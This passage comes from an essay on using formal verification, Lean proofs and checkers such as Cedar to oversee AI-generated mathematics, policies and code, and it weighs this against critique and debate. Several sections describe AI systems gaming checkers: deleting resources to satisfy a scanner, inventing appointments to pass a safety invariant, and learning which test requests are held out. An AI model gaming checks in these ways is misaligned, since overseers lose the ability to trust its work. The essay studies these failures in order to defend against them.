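∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A mathematician who knows Lean can find the mistake by reading one line. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof to know what the model proved.

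Shared definitions also help mathematicians. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. The paper has 199 pages, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the Lean statement has nine lines and takes its definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which leaves little room to rig the statement. Experts have checked Mathlib's definitions, and anyone can rerun the proof. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met. Nothing outside the proof can make it out of date either, because the whole numbers don't change.

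The zeta result was part of a release of 722 papers on 372 problems. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. This is weaker evidence for machine checking than it might seem, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, in a paper the other two depended on, and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

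For about 38 of the 290 results that have Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Some statements are also long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. People can still rely on the proof checker, but they first have to review a small library of definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

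### Five conditions

Practical work can follow the same pattern if it meets five conditions:

1. **The artifact has exact semantics.** Otherwise a proof is about somebody's guess at what the text does.
2. **The verifier reaches a decision in reasonable time.** In mathematics the AI system supplies every step, so the checker only has to follow them. An SMT solver usually has to find the answer itself, which is why Cedar's designers restricted the language. Even following steps can be expensive: Xena's author ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
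3. **The specification is easier to judge than the artifact.** If it isn't, people have only exchanged one difficult review for another.
4. **The harm shows up in the behaviour that the verifier models.** A false theorem is false inside the logic. A leaked medical record may involve a database, a backup and a person.
5. **The checker withstands optimisation.** An AI system may try thousands of outputs, and training may reward whichever ones pass. Lean's small kernel helps here, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes proofs that parts of it are correct, which exposed one soundness bug. But independent kernels are no complete protection, since Lean reports a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted.

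The table applies these conditions to the four kinds of artifact.

| Condition | Access policies in Cedar | Infrastructure code in Terraform | Smart contracts | Typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact semantics | Yes. Lean contains a full model of the language | No. The effects depend on cloud services that have no complete definition | Yes. Every computer on the network must get the same result | Mostly. Unsafe blocks and libraries in other languages escape the rules |
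| Reasonable time | Yes. Typical comparisons take milliseconds | Partly. Rules run quickly on one plan, but no verifier covers the whole deployment | Partly. Multiplying unknown amounts can defeat the solver | Yes for ordinary types. Refinement types may need a solver |
| Specification easier to judge | Yes for standing rules. Often no for a new request | Partly. "Delete no database" is easy, but a full list of what the owner needs is long | Partly. Good rules can be one line long but hard to think of | Yes for memory safety. Business rules still need an author |
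| Harm shows up in the model | Partly. The model covers wrong permissions but not wrong data | Partly. A plan lists deletions but not everything a service will do | Partly. Prices and messages come from outside | Partly. Memory faults show up, but a refund to the wrong person doesn't |
| Checker withstands optimisation | Mostly, if the AI system can't edit the target | No. Deleting a faulty resource can satisfy a scanner | Partly. A simplified model can hide a real fault | Mostly, if the project bans casts and unsafe code |

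Cedar is closest to mathematics and Terraform is furthest. The bottom row is the least certain, because researchers have studied gaming mainly in puzzles, proofs and ordinary programs.

The requirement matters as much as the language. "No request opens a record marked as sealed" meets all five conditions. "Doctors can read only their own patients' records" meets the fourth only if the lists of doctors are right. The smart contracts in the Balancer and Moonwell cases did well on exact semantics, but nobody had written the rule that mattered. Mistakes also do more harm outside mathematics. OpenAI could withdraw its three papers, whereas Balancer's users got back only part of their money.

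The pattern of checked proofs works almost as well for some ordinary software as it does for mathematical theorems. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system with no special training in theorem proving produced lean-zip, the verified compression library, by converting the C library zlib. A person doesn't need to know how compression works to judge lean-zip's theorem, which is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem is a weak specification on its own, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The AI system's version had to pass zlib's existing tests as well.

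### Can a specification reach the outside world?

The fourth condition is the subject of a wider dispute. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of powerful AI systems to prove limits on the harm those systems can do. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that people usually care about outcomes, but without a world model can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

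Their best argument is that testing can't provide the assurance that dangerous systems need. Developers tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. Engineers have faced this problem before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

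Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, but the threats that matter most are physical or social. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Companies have also had a strong incentive to prove that self-driving cars are safe, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

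Biology looks harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA synthesis machine won't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a useful model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't. For a virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and blocking it if so. This specification would be over-strict,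 since it would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body.

The same idea could help with Terraform. A model of AWS could treat any change to an existing database as one that might delete it, except for a short list of changes that engineers know to be harmless. A verifier using this model would reject the clinic's encryption change even if the model didn't describe how AWS handles encryption. It would also reject many harmless changes, and its guarantee would fail if AWS started handling a change on the list differently. Smart-contract provers already do something similar when they let a price feed return any positive number.

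The reply works less well where people are part of the system. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need. Ammann avoids much of this difficulty by recommending the approach for power grids, supply chains and software, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Another of Dickson's objections was partly a misreading. Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment that Dalrymple and colleagues don't promise a failure rate of zero, since their specifications can set a limit on the probability of harm.

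Dickson also doubts that people could check such proofs as easily as mathematical ones. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, but the buyer of a DNA machine can't easily confirm that the machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The clinic's problem is easier because it can compare its live policy with the one it checked. A customer of a managed service such as AgentCore has to trust that AWS runs the engine it describes.

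AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs. Ammann was encouraged when success on one mathematics benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in a year, a gain that now looks modest beside the Fermat proof. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), a newsletter, describes a benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications for which an AI system has to write verified code in Dafny, Verus or Lean. But because the specifications are supplied, the benchmark doesn't test whether AI can write them. Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but expected the trouble to come earlier, in building the model and deciding what to require, and better provers don't settle that concern.

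The two sides disagree less about policies and code than their titles suggest. Dickson thinks verifying the software of AI systems is worthwhile, and Ammann counts secure software among the main benefits of the approach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* dismisses the biological proposals as far beyond the state of the art. He broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. A proof that an AI-written program has no memory faults is little evidence about what the AI will write next.

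### Permitted changes that together do harm

Combining two theorems only ever produces more true statements. Permitted actions don't combine so safely.

Suppose the clinic has the corrected policy and lets an AI agent that manages the rota add doctors to patients' lists. When a doctor is away, the agent adds a colleague to the lists of that doctor's patients and never removes anyone. Each change is permitted and looks sensible. After a year, every doctor is on every list and can read every unsealed record. The clinic has the same problem it had with the "treating doctor" role, although the solver's proof about the policy is still true.

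To catch this, the verifier has to consider how actions change the data. Let s be the current lists, a an action and next(s, a) the lists afterwards. The clinic could define lists as safe if every doctor on them has a current appointment with the patient or is covering for someone who does. The verifier would then have to prove two things about the agent's permissions, much as a prover does for an invariant of a smart contract:

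```
safe(s)                                   for the lists at the start
safe(s)  ∧  permitted(s, a)  ⇒  safe(next(s, a))
```

This check would fail because a doctor's cover can end while the doctor is still on the list, and the check has to treat the passing of time as one of the actions. The clinic could fix this by making entries expire. But if the agent can also create appointments, it can make any list count as safe by inventing an appointment, so the model has to cover appointments too. The clinic can stop extending the model when an entry depends on something the agent can't do, such as a patient confirming a visit. The model still doesn't cover whether that patient really saw Dr Osei.

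Such questions can also be too hard for any verifier. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can always determine whether a series of permitted changes could eventually give somebody a particular right. Their result covers access systems in general. A system with simpler rules for changing permissions can avoid this limit, as Cedar avoids undecidable questions about single policies.

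Monitoring is an easier but weaker defence. Ammann recommends software that compares a running system with the model's predictions and switches to a safer mode when they diverge. The clinic could track the average number of doctors on a list and suspend the agent's permission if that average rose from three to ten. This would limit the damage without anyone having to foresee its cause, but it would miss an agent that added doctors slowly enough or to only one patient's list.

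### When an AI system writes both the artifact and the specification

Mathematics already has a very large example of this. The AI company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them hold the essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The post argues that Axiom's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

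That argument works, but only in one direction. If the definitions had left out a group, the theorem would be false, and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. But if one definition were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, though it would no longer be the classification.

Specifications for practical work mostly fail by requiring too little, which a proof can't detect. When an AI system leaves a requirement out of the refund function's specification, the proof gets easier. A target with a floor and a ceiling, as in AutoCedar, can expose a mistake in one of them, because no policy can satisfy both if the floor is above the ceiling. But if the floor, the ceiling and the policy all share a misreading, such as of the "treating doctor" role, the policy would still pass.

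Useful evidence therefore has to come from something the system didn't write. At the clinic, this could be the old policy, a standing rule or a few dozen requests that staff have already decided. If Dr Osei once asked for Ms Haddad's record and the clinic refused, replaying that request would expose the mistake even though nobody had reviewed the new specification. Even a small set of past requests can help catch accidental errors, but it gives less protection against a system that has learned which requests are in the set.

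### Critique and debate

Other methods of scalable oversight need no formal semantics. In AI critique, one system looks for faults in another's work and a person judges the objections. In debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that people can judge a single disputed point even when they can't judge the whole, and that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

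Suppose one system defends the clinic's original policy and another attacks it. The attacker says that Dr Osei can read Ms Haddad's record. The defender replies that this can't happen because the clinic assigns the role "treating doctor" separately for each patient. The administrator can decide who is right by knowing how the clinic assigns roles, without understanding Cedar. A verifier couldn't have decided it, because that information isn't in the schema.

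| | Formal verifier | AI critique or debate |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Exact semantics and a specification | A person who can judge the disputed points |
| Questions it can address | Whether the artifact meets the specification | Also whether the specification is right and whether the change is a good idea |
| What a finding is worth | Somebody can run the counterexample | It depends on the argument |
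| What it means to find nothing | No modelled input breaks the specification | The critic found no fault that convinced the judge |
| How it can mislead people | The specification is wrong | The better arguer wins, or both systems share a blind spot |

The bottom two rows show why critique can't replace verification for access rules or contracts, where an attacker may need only one unnoticed case. Critique is still needed to judge whether doctors should read records through the application at all, which verification can't determine. The two work well together when a debate depends on what the policy permits, because Cedar can settle that point.

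Asking for a proof may also help an AI system find bugs. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, reports in *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) that frontier models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to prove the same C++ code correct in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. The company gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Proof attempts probably expose these bugs because a reviewer can skip a case that looks routine, while a proof must cover every case and fails at the faulty one.
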